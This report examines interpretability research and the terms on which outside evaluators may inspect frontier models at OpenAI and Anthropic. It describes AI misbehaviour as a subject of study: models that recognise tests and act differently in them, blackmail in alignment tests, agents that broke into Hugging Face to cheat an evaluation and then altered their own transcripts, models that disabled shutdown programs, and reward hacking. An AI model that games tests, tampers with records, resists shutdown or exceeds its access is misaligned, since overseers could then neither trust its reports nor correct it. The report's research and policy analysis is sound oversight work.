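| Sparse autoencoders | Conjecture, non-profit researchers and Anthropic | Anthropic, OpenAI | Stanford, Bristol, MIT, Google DeepMind |
| Emergent misalignment | Non-profits and universities | The same outsiders, by fine-tuning; OpenAI, from the inside | Imperial College and Google DeepMind, on open models |
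| Circuit tracing | Students with Google DeepMind, then Anthropic | Anthropic | Several groups on open models; Transluce |
| Readable neurons | Goodfire, building on earlier work | Nobody, in public | Stanford, the Alignment Research Center, Google DeepMind, inneratom-ai |

Ideas came from both groups, so these cases are no reason to leave inventing methods to just one of them. Developers did nearly all the work inside large closed models because nobody else could. They also produced some of the best criticism, such as Google DeepMind's results on autoencoders.

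The two groups are less separate than the names of their institutions make them look. Nanda helped with the MIT study of autoencoders, the small models of emergent misalignment and the students' transcoders, as well as his own team's work. Cunningham later joined Anthropic. When outsiders and a developer share researchers, ideas travel faster, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between groups with no researchers in common. A project with a co-author at Google DeepMind also depends, at least in part, on that company's willingness to let its staff publish.

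Like the historical cases, these three are well known partly because they worked out. A method a company kept to itself, or a discovery outsiders couldn't follow up without access, would not be on the list. Even if nine out of ten useful findings never left the company that made them, the tenth would still look like a successful exchange.

The cases also can't show what would have happened under another arrangement. With access to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, a university might have found the weaknesses of autoencoders before other groups spent a year on them, or it might have been as enthusiastic about them as everyone else. Access alone doesn't guarantee that anyone will check. InceptionV1's weights were public throughout the six years in which Cammarata's car example helped persuade the field that neurons were hopelessly tangled, and the person who finally went back to the circuit was one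 of those who had first described it.

In all three sequences, outsiders tested a developer's method or reproduced an effect in another model, but they never checked the developer's explanation of the closed model itself. Tracing the Dallas question through Google's small Gemma model can show that the method works there, and perhaps that Gemma also uses Texas as an intermediate step, but not whether Anthropic's graph for Claude is correct.

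## What developers report from inside deployed systems, and what others can check

A mistake in Anthropic's graph for the Dallas question would do little harm. But developers now also look inside new models to help decide whether to release them, and inside existing ones to find out why they misbehaved. Outsiders can check much less of this work than they can of a published method.

### Tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

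Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it ran its existing alignment tests, which put a model in invented situations where it could do something harmful, such as blackmail someone. The rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%. Retelling the case, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain that the model had become much better at recognising tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

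If a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use, auditors can't rely on the usual statistics to estimate how often it misbehaves. An auditor who saw no misbehaviour in 200 tests could normally be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1.5%, but that calculation assumes the model behaves the same way in both settings.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering to make Sonnet 4.5 treat alignment tests less like tests. In steering, a researcher takes one prompt that looks like a test and one that doesn't, and subtracts the second prompt's activations from the first's. The resulting list of numbers, *v*, should represent "this is a test". During the alignment tests, the researcher replaces the model's activations *a* with *a* − *αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the steering. With a *v* from a single pair of prompts, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time, and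 sparse autoencoders did no better.

The 8% is hard to interpret because *v* may contain more than the idea of a test. Smith and the team point out that it could include something related to misbehaviour, which would cause the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. They don't think this happened here, but they report that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. Picking whichever vector produced the most blackmail would give too high a figure, so researchers should choose a vector only by how well it suppresses evaluation awareness. The result is fairly good evidence that the original 0% was misleading, but weak evidence of how often the model would misbehave with customers.

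Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic doesn't give them Sonnet 4.5's activations, but they can look for a similar effect in other models. Hua and colleagues, for example, studied evaluation awareness in an open-weight model by training it on specially written documents. Such work can show whether steering suppresses evaluation awareness in general, but not whether 8% is the right figure for Sonnet.

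### What Claude Opus 4.6 left unwritten

A model may also treat a situation as a test without writing anything about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for this in Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The researchers trained two copies of the model together. One copy describes an activation in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more the training rewards both copies. As Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so researchers can't check a description directly and use the reconstruction as a substitute.

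In some of the audit's conversations, the descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 took the situation to be a test, although this didn't appear in its written output. The researchers supported their case studies with other methods, including other interpretability techniques.

Nothing in the training explicitly rewards a description for being true, so a description might include an invented detail and still contain enough for the second copy to rebuild the activation. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical forum post, objects that the tool can hallucinate the thoughts researchers want to monitor, and that researchers can't trace which part of an activation produced a given description.

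Outsiders can't test this objection on Opus 4.6, but they can test it on popular open-weight models, for which Anthropic released training code and trained versions of the tool. Karvonen and colleagues also used open-weight models when they got disappointing results with natural-language autoencoders. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents with the tool investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than agents without it, and could succeed without the model's training data. This result is more favorable to white-box tools than AuditBench's, but it comes from the team that built the tool.

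### Investigations after something has gone wrong

Anthropic has also begun to look inside its models after incidents. Its *Alignment* page lists an assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents and an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude in tests and internal use. Lindsey writes that the interpretability team has invested heavily in such investigations, including one into an incident during cybersecurity testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. These investigations often depend on working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation drove the decision. The owner of an attacked system can confirm a break-in from its own logs but cannot check Anthropic's account of why the model did it.

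In OpenAI's largest incident, in July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. Staff from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, along with a message board the agents used. METR found that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

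Activations might have provided a record that was harder to tamper with, but Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that by the time METR asked, its own researchers couldn't either. Requiring developers to keep any model involved in a serious incident in working order would help their own staff as much as outside investigators.

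Goodfire, an outside company, has since worked on detecting this kind of cheating. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and describes probes that detect it. To use such a probe on its own agents, OpenAI would still have to run it on their activations.

### Findings that needed no look inside

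Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained a worrying behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro without using its activations. The model had a list of mathematics problems and a warning that it would shut down before it finished them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when asked to allow the shutdown. White-box methods take a lot of resources to apply to such a large model, so the researchers read its written reasoning first. They concluded that Gemini was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow. When they specified in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

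Anyone who can prompt Gemini 2.5 Pro can repeat that experiment for as long as Google offers the model. In follow-up work, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. Google DeepMind's researchers could only guess why, because a developer's staff, like independent scientists, lack inside access to other developers' closed models.

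The same team read a large set of transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro and found some evaluation awareness and strange expressions of frustration, such as "My trust in reality is fading". The team didn't need white-box tools for this either, but outsiders can't check the findings because they don't have the transcripts. Whether outsiders can check a finding depends on who holds the evidence, which may be transcripts rather than activations.

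| Finding | What the researchers examined | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Steering made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave in tests | Activations | A similar effect in open-weight models |
| Opus 4.6 recognised tests without writing so | Activations | The method, on open-weight models |
| Confusion led Gemini 2.5 Pro to resist shutdown | Written reasoning and changed prompts | The claim itself, while the model is available |
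| Gemini 3 Pro showed evaluation awareness in training | Training transcripts | Nothing |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test | Transcripts | Two invited groups read the transcripts; nobody could query the main model |

### Why two developers stopped aiming for full explanation

Nanda opened a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with the Sonnet 4.5 case. Anthropic's researchers understood very little of what happened inside the model, but they partly repaired a broken safety test. His team at Google DeepMind concluded that it could do useful work without fully explaining a model.

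Smith and the team recommend starting from a "North Star", a goal that would help make very capable AI safe, and then finding a "proxy task", an experiment on today's models that shows whether the research is getting closer to that goal. If the goal is to stop models from behaving differently in tests, the task might be to suppress evaluation awareness in one current model. They came to want such tasks through their work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They had judged each autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilt a model's activations with few features switched on. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given error meant for any use people had in mind for the tool.

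Their other main argument is comparative advantage, the idea that people should do the work they are best placed to do relative to others. Interpretability researchers are used to working with activations, investigating one odd behaviour in depth and testing rival explanations of it. Staff at a developer also have the newest models, the training data and a lot of computing power. The team says it therefore picks projects it can do better than outsiders. It attributes part of the success of Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which then had five people, to being among the first to look inside each new model. The group also had private training records, so it could easily stumble on something interesting.

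This is a sensible way for Google employees to choose projects, but it's less helpful to outsiders. The team thinks the approach suits outsiders too, since simple methods need less computing power. But the team doesn't include tiny language models or GPT-2 among the settings where researchers should start exploring, because those models' quirks may not carry over to leading systems. Outsiders who follow this advice will often end up studying the behaviour of recent large models, where developers' staff have the biggest advantage.

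One commenter on the post objected more generally that important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and asked what Newton or Darwin would have done if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Google DeepMind's team wants its work to pay off within roughly ten years, and likes to see signs of progress within two weeks. Smith and the team say that the objection might be right and that they disagree among themselves about it. They want some researchers to follow their curiosity but think too many already do, because they enjoy it.

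That argument concerns what the next researcher should do, so its strength depends on what other researchers are doing. In 2025, the team found it hard to tell whether too many people were pursuing full reverse-engineering. A year later, Anthropic's team had also moved away from it, which weakens the case for one more researcher to switch.

Anthropic announced on 3 December 2026 that its interpretability team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey attributes the change mostly to incidents involving the company's models, which had created a demand for explanations. The company also wanted to predict how training would shape future models. Relying on models' written reasoning was also becoming riskier. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

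The team's current work includes monitoring models for misbehaviour they don't put into words and finding what causes unwanted behaviour. According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese summary of the update, Anthropic does not consider its white-box monitors reliable enough to be a main line of defence, though they can catch problems that other monitors miss. To find a cause, researchers change the context, run the model again, examine its activations and try to locate the components responsible. AI agents have made some early progress in locating these components.

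Anthropic is also continuing some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

### Who is left to pursue the longer programme

According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, Nanda thought by 2025 that the most ambitious vision of the field was "probably dead". Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's early work on sparse autoencoders, disagreed and published a defence of that vision days after Google DeepMind's post. OpenAI's work on sparse networks that people can read more easily belongs to the same tradition, so not every large developer has left it.

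Some outsiders propose a third approach. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both sides of this debate are partly right and that both miss something. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026), of the non-profit Transluce, proposes training one AI model on a large and varied collection of experiments on another. People could then ask it, for example, whether the other model has a hidden objective. This is as ambitious as reverse-engineering, but people would rely partly on a second network to understand the first, and they would need good reasons to trust it. Transluce could try this on open-weight models, but for a closed model it would need the developer to allow a very large number of experiments.

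Interpretability start-ups may not stay independent of developers. If the talks that The Information reported led to OpenAI buying Goodfire, developers' share of the 122 interpretability staff in McAleese's estimates would rise from 33% to 57%. Those figures exclude anyone already working on interpretability at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

Much of the long-term work therefore falls to university groups and non-profits, which mostly can't find out whether their methods explain a leading closed system.

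### The model access gap

*Model access for third-parties* calls the difference between what a developer's employees and outside safety researchers can do with its models the "model access gap". It lists five causes, starting with the one its author expects to matter most:

- The developer never releases its best models.
- It releases them months after its own staff start using them.
- The public version refuses requests that the internal version accepts.
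- Outsiders can't afford to use the model as heavily as employees do.
- Outsiders can't train it further for their own kind of work.

The essay is mainly about using models to get work done. One reader replied that access for studying models is about equally important and requires different things, such as fine-tuning, access to internals and the ability to write the beginning of a model's reply. A researcher with an unlimited chatbot subscription may be able to write code as fast as anyone at Anthropic without seeing any of Claude's activations. With the weights of an older open model, the same researcher could look at every activation but would have a worse assistant.

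The two gaps still affect each other, because AI agents now do some interpretability research themselves. The essay cites a forecast in which the best internal models speed up software research 2.8 times in June 2028 and 84 times in February 2029. Someone using a six-month-old model would get speed-ups of about 1.5 and 3.3 times on those dates. The insiders' advantage would grow from less than twofold to about twenty-five-fold, even though the delay stayed at six months. These numbers are guesses, and the author expects them to overstate the gap because outsiders will focus on work where AI helps less. But any fixed delay will put outsiders further behind if progress speeds up.

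According to the essay, the most powerful internal models weren't for sale in late June 2026, and hardly any outside safety groups had access to them. Anthropic then released Claude Fable to the public with strict safeguards. In the comments on the essay, one researcher said that safeguards had become a huge problem for work on controlling AI systems. Another commenter wrote that Apollo Research had no version of Fable without the restrictions on AI research. METR, by contrast, said publicly that OpenAI had given it GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for a test before release.

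Outsiders can't easily measure this gap, because evaluators don't always say what access they have. One participant defended withholding this information, saying that other groups would otherwise ask developers for the same access. Others thought this was a poor reason for evaluators not to disclose that they were denied something they needed.

Access for studying models has improved more slowly and for fewer people. As late as September, Apollo Research complained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. A few evaluators have since started working inside developers, but this gives ordinary university groups no way to read a leading closed model's activations.

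The gap between developers and outsiders in studying models might narrow for commercial reasons. As AI companies worry more about spies and careless employees, they will want ways to fine-tune a model that are safe even if the person using them is malicious or careless. The reader who separated the two kinds of access expects this to make it easier to let outsiders fine-tune models too.

### Asking developers whether outside findings hold

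Developers could tell independent researchers more without giving them access to closed models. In *The Missing Feedback Loop in AI Safety Research*, Necula (2026) proposes that developers routinely report what happens when they apply independent researchers' methods to their closed models, or look in those models for effects that independent researchers study. Necula, who is fairly new to the field, thinks independent researchers have to choose projects largely by their beliefs about what AI safety research should be, because they get no evidence from the models that matter most.

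The exchange of methods between developers and outsiders already works well. Anthropic published a tool called the Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts a model represents partway through a computation. It relies on tables showing how much a small change in each activation would affect later ones, averaged over many positions in a text. The values are very noisy at some positions, which can give the average the wrong sign. For example, if an entry is 2 at four positions and −18 at a fifth, the average is −2. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into groups, makes a table for each and learns to ignore the groups that give poor readings. It also uses an idea from another improved lens, published on the forum LessWrong. Outsiders can download the code and try the improved lens on an open-weight Qwen model. Under Necula's proposal,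 Anthropic would also routinely report how such outside improvements perform on its latest Claude models.

Necula calls this a relatively small effort for developers, and for some findings it would be. A company that already records activations could train a probe like Goodfire's fairly cheaply if it had labelled examples of cheating. Other methods cost far more because someone must first train an autoencoder or transcoders for the model in question. Google DeepMind's researchers avoided white-box methods on Gemini 2.5 Pro partly because of the expense, even though the project was their own. The staff who would run these tests are also trying to produce safety tools within 18 months.

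Publishing the answers could be harder than getting them. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee said that papers there went through an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look. Those reviewers would find plenty to object to in a regular bulletin on which published flaws also exist in the company's own products. Some objections would be reasonable, because confirming that an attack works on a closed model helps people who want to use the attack.

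Developers might also test only the methods they expect to succeed. An outside panel could choose the tests, and the developer could publish the list before running them, so that readers would notice if a result was missing. The reports would also need to be specific. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could verify or disprove. A statement like "We saw similar effects in our models" would have the same problem. If a developer instead named the model version and reported that removing a certain direction cut misaligned answers from 20% to 3% in 500 trials, an evaluator with temporary access could repeat the test.

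Cammarata's claim about readable neurons would be a good place to start. If Anthropic or OpenAI found that the neurons in its best model were no easier to read than before, even a short report with the numbers could save other groups months of work.

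## The terms on which outsiders are let inside

An evaluator who wants to repeat a developer's experiment on a closed model needs the developer's permission, which usually comes with conditions. These conditions vary a good deal and determine how far the evaluator can check the developer's account of the model.

| Arrangement | What researchers can see | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | Who can block publication |
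|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Weights and activations, rarely training data | The researcher or a grant | The researcher | Nobody |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | Activations of large open-weight models | The US government | The researcher | Nobody |
| A developer's fellowship | Mostly open-weight models and public services | The developer | The fellow and a mentor on its staff | Programmes aim to publish, but the developer supervises the work |
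| Government institutes | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Taxpayers | The institute, within that agreement | The government, and the developer where its secrets are involved |
| Embedded assessors | Selected internal models, records and staff | Varies | The assessor, within an agreed scope | The developer, for confidential details and sometimes whole subjects |

### Sharing the cost of open models

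Open-weight models give researchers the most freedom, because nobody has to approve a project before it starts or a paper before it appears. A few models, such as the OLMo models from the non-profit Ai2, come with their training data and checkpoints. The main obstacle is the cost of hardware. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A university group would need at least 11 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it.

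The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) spreads that cost over many users. David Bau's group at Northeastern University leads the project, with $9 million from the US National Science Foundation. NDIF keeps large open-weight models running on shared computers. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which activations to read or change and sends it to NDIF's server, which runs it on a shared copy of the model and returns the results. A student with a laptop could swap "Texas" for "California" inside a model too large for their department's computers.

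Developers could offer something similar for closed models, since the weights would stay on their servers, but they would have to be careful about what researchers could download. Many steps in a network multiply a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* to get *y* = *Wx*. Anyone who can download both *x* and *y* for enough different inputs can solve for *W*. If *x* has 8,000 entries, about 8,000 tokens could be enough in principle, roughly the length of a long magazine article. Rounding errors would make this harder in practice, but a developer has good reason to treat unlimited access to raw activations almost as seriously as access to the weights. It could let researchers download summaries instead, such as a probe's accuracy or the change in the model's answer, which reveal far less.

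### Fellowships and government testers

Fellowships let outsiders work with a developer's staff but often give them little additional access to its models. Anthropic gives its fellows a stipend, a computing budget and a mentor for several months. They mostly use open-weight models and public services, and aim to produce a public paper. This arrangement has worked well for inventing and spreading methods, as with the open version of Anthropic's circuit-tracing tools. But the fellows are not independent in the sense used here, because the developer pays them, and they usually can't check an explanation of Claude.

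Government institutes depend on developers for access, though not for money, because Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test models under voluntary agreements. In 2025 OpenAI gave both institutes, along with METR, Apollo Research and another evaluator, early checkpoints of its o3 model, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). At the time, outside testers worked under confidentiality rules, and OpenAI reviewed what they wanted to publish. An institute that published something a developer disliked could get less time with the next model, and its government may also hope that the same company will build a data centre in the country.

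In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further, each letting METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the companies had made no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those identified in the report. The pilot showed that rival companies were willing to give the same evaluator access to their internal models for a month.

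### The September pledges

In September 2026, after details of the attack on Hugging Face had come out, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is less specific than Altman's promise.

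On 18 September a group of evaluation organisations published a letter setting out what they would want in return. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks every leading developer to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements with one another and with the company's staff. It says evaluators should keep full editorial control and publish their methods and the terms of their access, and that a developer should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter also demands the same access an internal assessor would have, a route to the company's board and protection from retaliation. Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell were among the first signatories,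 whose number later passed 200.

The letter's idea of independence is looser than this report's in one respect. It rules out payment that depends on the findings, but a developer could still pay an evaluator a fixed fee. Companies pay their financial auditors this way, and it is easier to arrange than public funding. However, this arrangement also leaves the developer free to choose a different evaluator the next year.

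### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced Transluce, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers them good choices and quotes much of OpenAI's description of what each would do.

Transluce, the non-profit whose researchers challenged circuit tracing, published the fullest account of its terms of access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, its staff have six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch behaviour such as deception. They can use a few models, including at least one that is internal-only, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also study selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests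 for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

OpenAI does not pay Transluce or its staff, but it covers computing costs and supplies devices and desks. It also approves the people Transluce sends. Transluce writes the report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version, so if a test missed deception in a model that OpenAI never released, only that committee and the company would read about it. This restriction is serious because the strongest models may stay inside the company for months.

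Apollo Research has more time and people. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They want to know whether a model might subvert its own or its successors' safeguards, and whether anyone would notice. The assessment takes the form of four claims to check:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
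- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's own staff were using them.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

This follows the design Apollo recommended in September in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which evaluators test specific safety claims. It suits outsiders well because a developer that has written down a claim can't easily change it after seeing the result.

For the first stage, OpenAI agreed to provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of attempts to correct the models, and researchers who could explain them. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

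Apollo is also restricted in publishing what it learns from conversation. For example, if an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor stopped working after retraining, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects readers from unverified claims, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish facts that are not in the company's files.

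METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. METR can sample from relevant checkpoints and read transcripts and monitoring records from the run. Within those limits, it sets its own priorities, repeats its searches and designs experiments to draw out behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, this one of its monitors.

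Of the four groups, only Goodfire's researchers have a remit to analyse model internals. They will use the company's own platform to help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI calls its own researchers the "primary audience" for this work, though Goodfire will also publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

| Assessor | Main question | Closest of the four interpretability jobs | What limits its independence |
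|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Do OpenAI's tests catch bad behaviour? | Checking, though of tests, not explanations | Can't publish on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research | Could a model subvert its safeguards unnoticed? | Checking the developer's claims | Redactions, and rules on using what staff say |
| METR | What went wrong in one large training run? | Investigating a particular system | OpenAI chose the run and controls confidential details |
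| Goodfire | What do internals reveal during training? | Applying methods and helping staff act on results | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

None of the four is fully independent by the definition used here, because OpenAI keeps some power over what outsiders can publish. Applied strictly, that definition would exclude almost anyone a company trusts with confidential information. Transluce is close to financially independent, and both Transluce and Apollo can tell readers when a missing passage affected their conclusions.

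The larger problem for interpretability is how the work is divided. Three groups of outsiders will check OpenAI's tests, claims and training, mostly through behaviour and records. The one group that will look inside the models will report mainly to OpenAI. Nobody has the job of testing whether an explanation OpenAI has already published, such as the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, is right.

### What the critics wanted

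Researchers outside the companies soon complained that this was not what Altman had promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems.

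Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Apollo's staff must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Assessors most need to hear from employees who think a manager has ignored a dangerous result, and those employees would probably mind OpenAI's involvement.

By 4 December, people inside the programme were complaining. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo says the terms fall short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent it from reaching a definite finding.

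This is a bigger problem for some of Apollo's four claims than for others. A single example of training that rewarded subversion would refute the claim that training did not encourage it, even if Apollo had seen only a small part of the run. To support that claim, Apollo would have to look nearly everywhere. If it examined a tenth of the training, it would have a 90% chance of missing a problem confined to one randomly placed episode. Narrow access therefore makes a clean result weak evidence, though it is the result a developer is most likely to want to quote.

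Explaining why OpenAI is moving slowly, a spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships as it learns. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and they have a way to get formal statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had already asked, in its September principles, for time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

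Some of this is reasonable. METR's staff now work inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies have some reason to fear leaks. But protecting trade secrets is a better reason to check reports before publication than to keep Slack from people who have signed a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment, with broader access, in early 2027. Whether OpenAI lets Transluce publish on internal-only models then will be a good sign of how much of its September promise it intends to keep.

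### How far Anthropic has got

Anthropic started a month earlier and appears to have gone further. On 15 October it announced that a team from METR had begun working with access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The company can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions.

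The first results came three weeks later, from METR's study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is some evidence that the arrangement works, because an embedded evaluator publicly disagreed with its host on an important point.

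METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The contrast with the early 2026 pilot suggests that an evaluator who sees more of a company's secrets can reach a better-informed conclusion but may have to leave more of the evidence out.

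An interpretability report would have the same problem. Suppose METR examined why Claude had attacked a computer system and concluded that a certain stage of training was responsible. Anthropic could let METR publish that conclusion but remove every detail of the training. Other researchers would know METR's conclusion but couldn't look for the same cause in an open-weight model, which is how they have tested most of what developers have published so far.

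Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, and it was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. Its largest agreement is with Accenture. Anthropic says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. This will include attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their alignment and safeguards.

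Accenture is an awkward choice for this role. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group to help Accenture's clients use Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. The Forum's letter says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, and this partnership seems too large to meet that standard. Anthropic itself says that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government money would be better than paying Accenture directly.

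The early results also include little about interpretability. METR's first reports from inside Anthropic concern the speed of research, and outsiders still haven't published a check of the company's account of what happens inside a Claude model. They probably have enough access to do one, and it would be a good use of a few weeks.

### Who checks the evaluators

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still have reasons to go easy on it. The AI Evaluator Forum tried to address this in December 2025 with AEF-1, a standard and checklist for the conditions under which independent evaluators work. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its OpenAI pilot, which will let readers compare them with the terms of other evaluations that use the checklist.

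Transluce also founded and chairs the Forum, according to the Forum's *Governance* page. That is a reason to listen to people outside the group, though it doesn't make AEF-1 a bad standard, since professional bodies often write rules for their own members. One outsider, Joe Bak-Coleman, traces the ties among the Forum's twelve members in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). One METR board member was a founding adviser at Transluce, and the chief executive of another member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy. Many of the groups also grew with money from charities linked to effective altruism.

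In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Donors to an evaluator can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator must disclose any ownership stake held by a competitor of the company under evaluation, but the standard doesn't expressly bar that competitor from controlling the evaluator. No checklist can remove an evaluator's fear that it won't be invited back after a harsh report.

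The last point is the hardest to fix, and it applies even to a courteous evaluator with no financial stake in the developer. Michael Wagner complained that Meta's election studies had independence only by permission, and the same is true of every agreement described here. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic shows that fear of losing access doesn't always stop an evaluator from disagreeing with a developer. It would be more reassuring if developers could not choose whether to renew these agreements.

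Some of the other ties are harder to avoid than Bak-Coleman acknowledges. A person who can tell whether a training run went wrong has often worked on one, so a ban on former employees would exclude some of the most capable evaluators. Waiting periods are a better remedy. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes provisions on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". An interpretability researcher who had to wait a year before joining the company would have less reason to shape a report to win a job there.

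### Goodfire as a business

Goodfire is an example of how these interests can overlap. Tom McGrath worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind before co-founding the company in 2024. In April 2025 Goodfire raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic, in a round led by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

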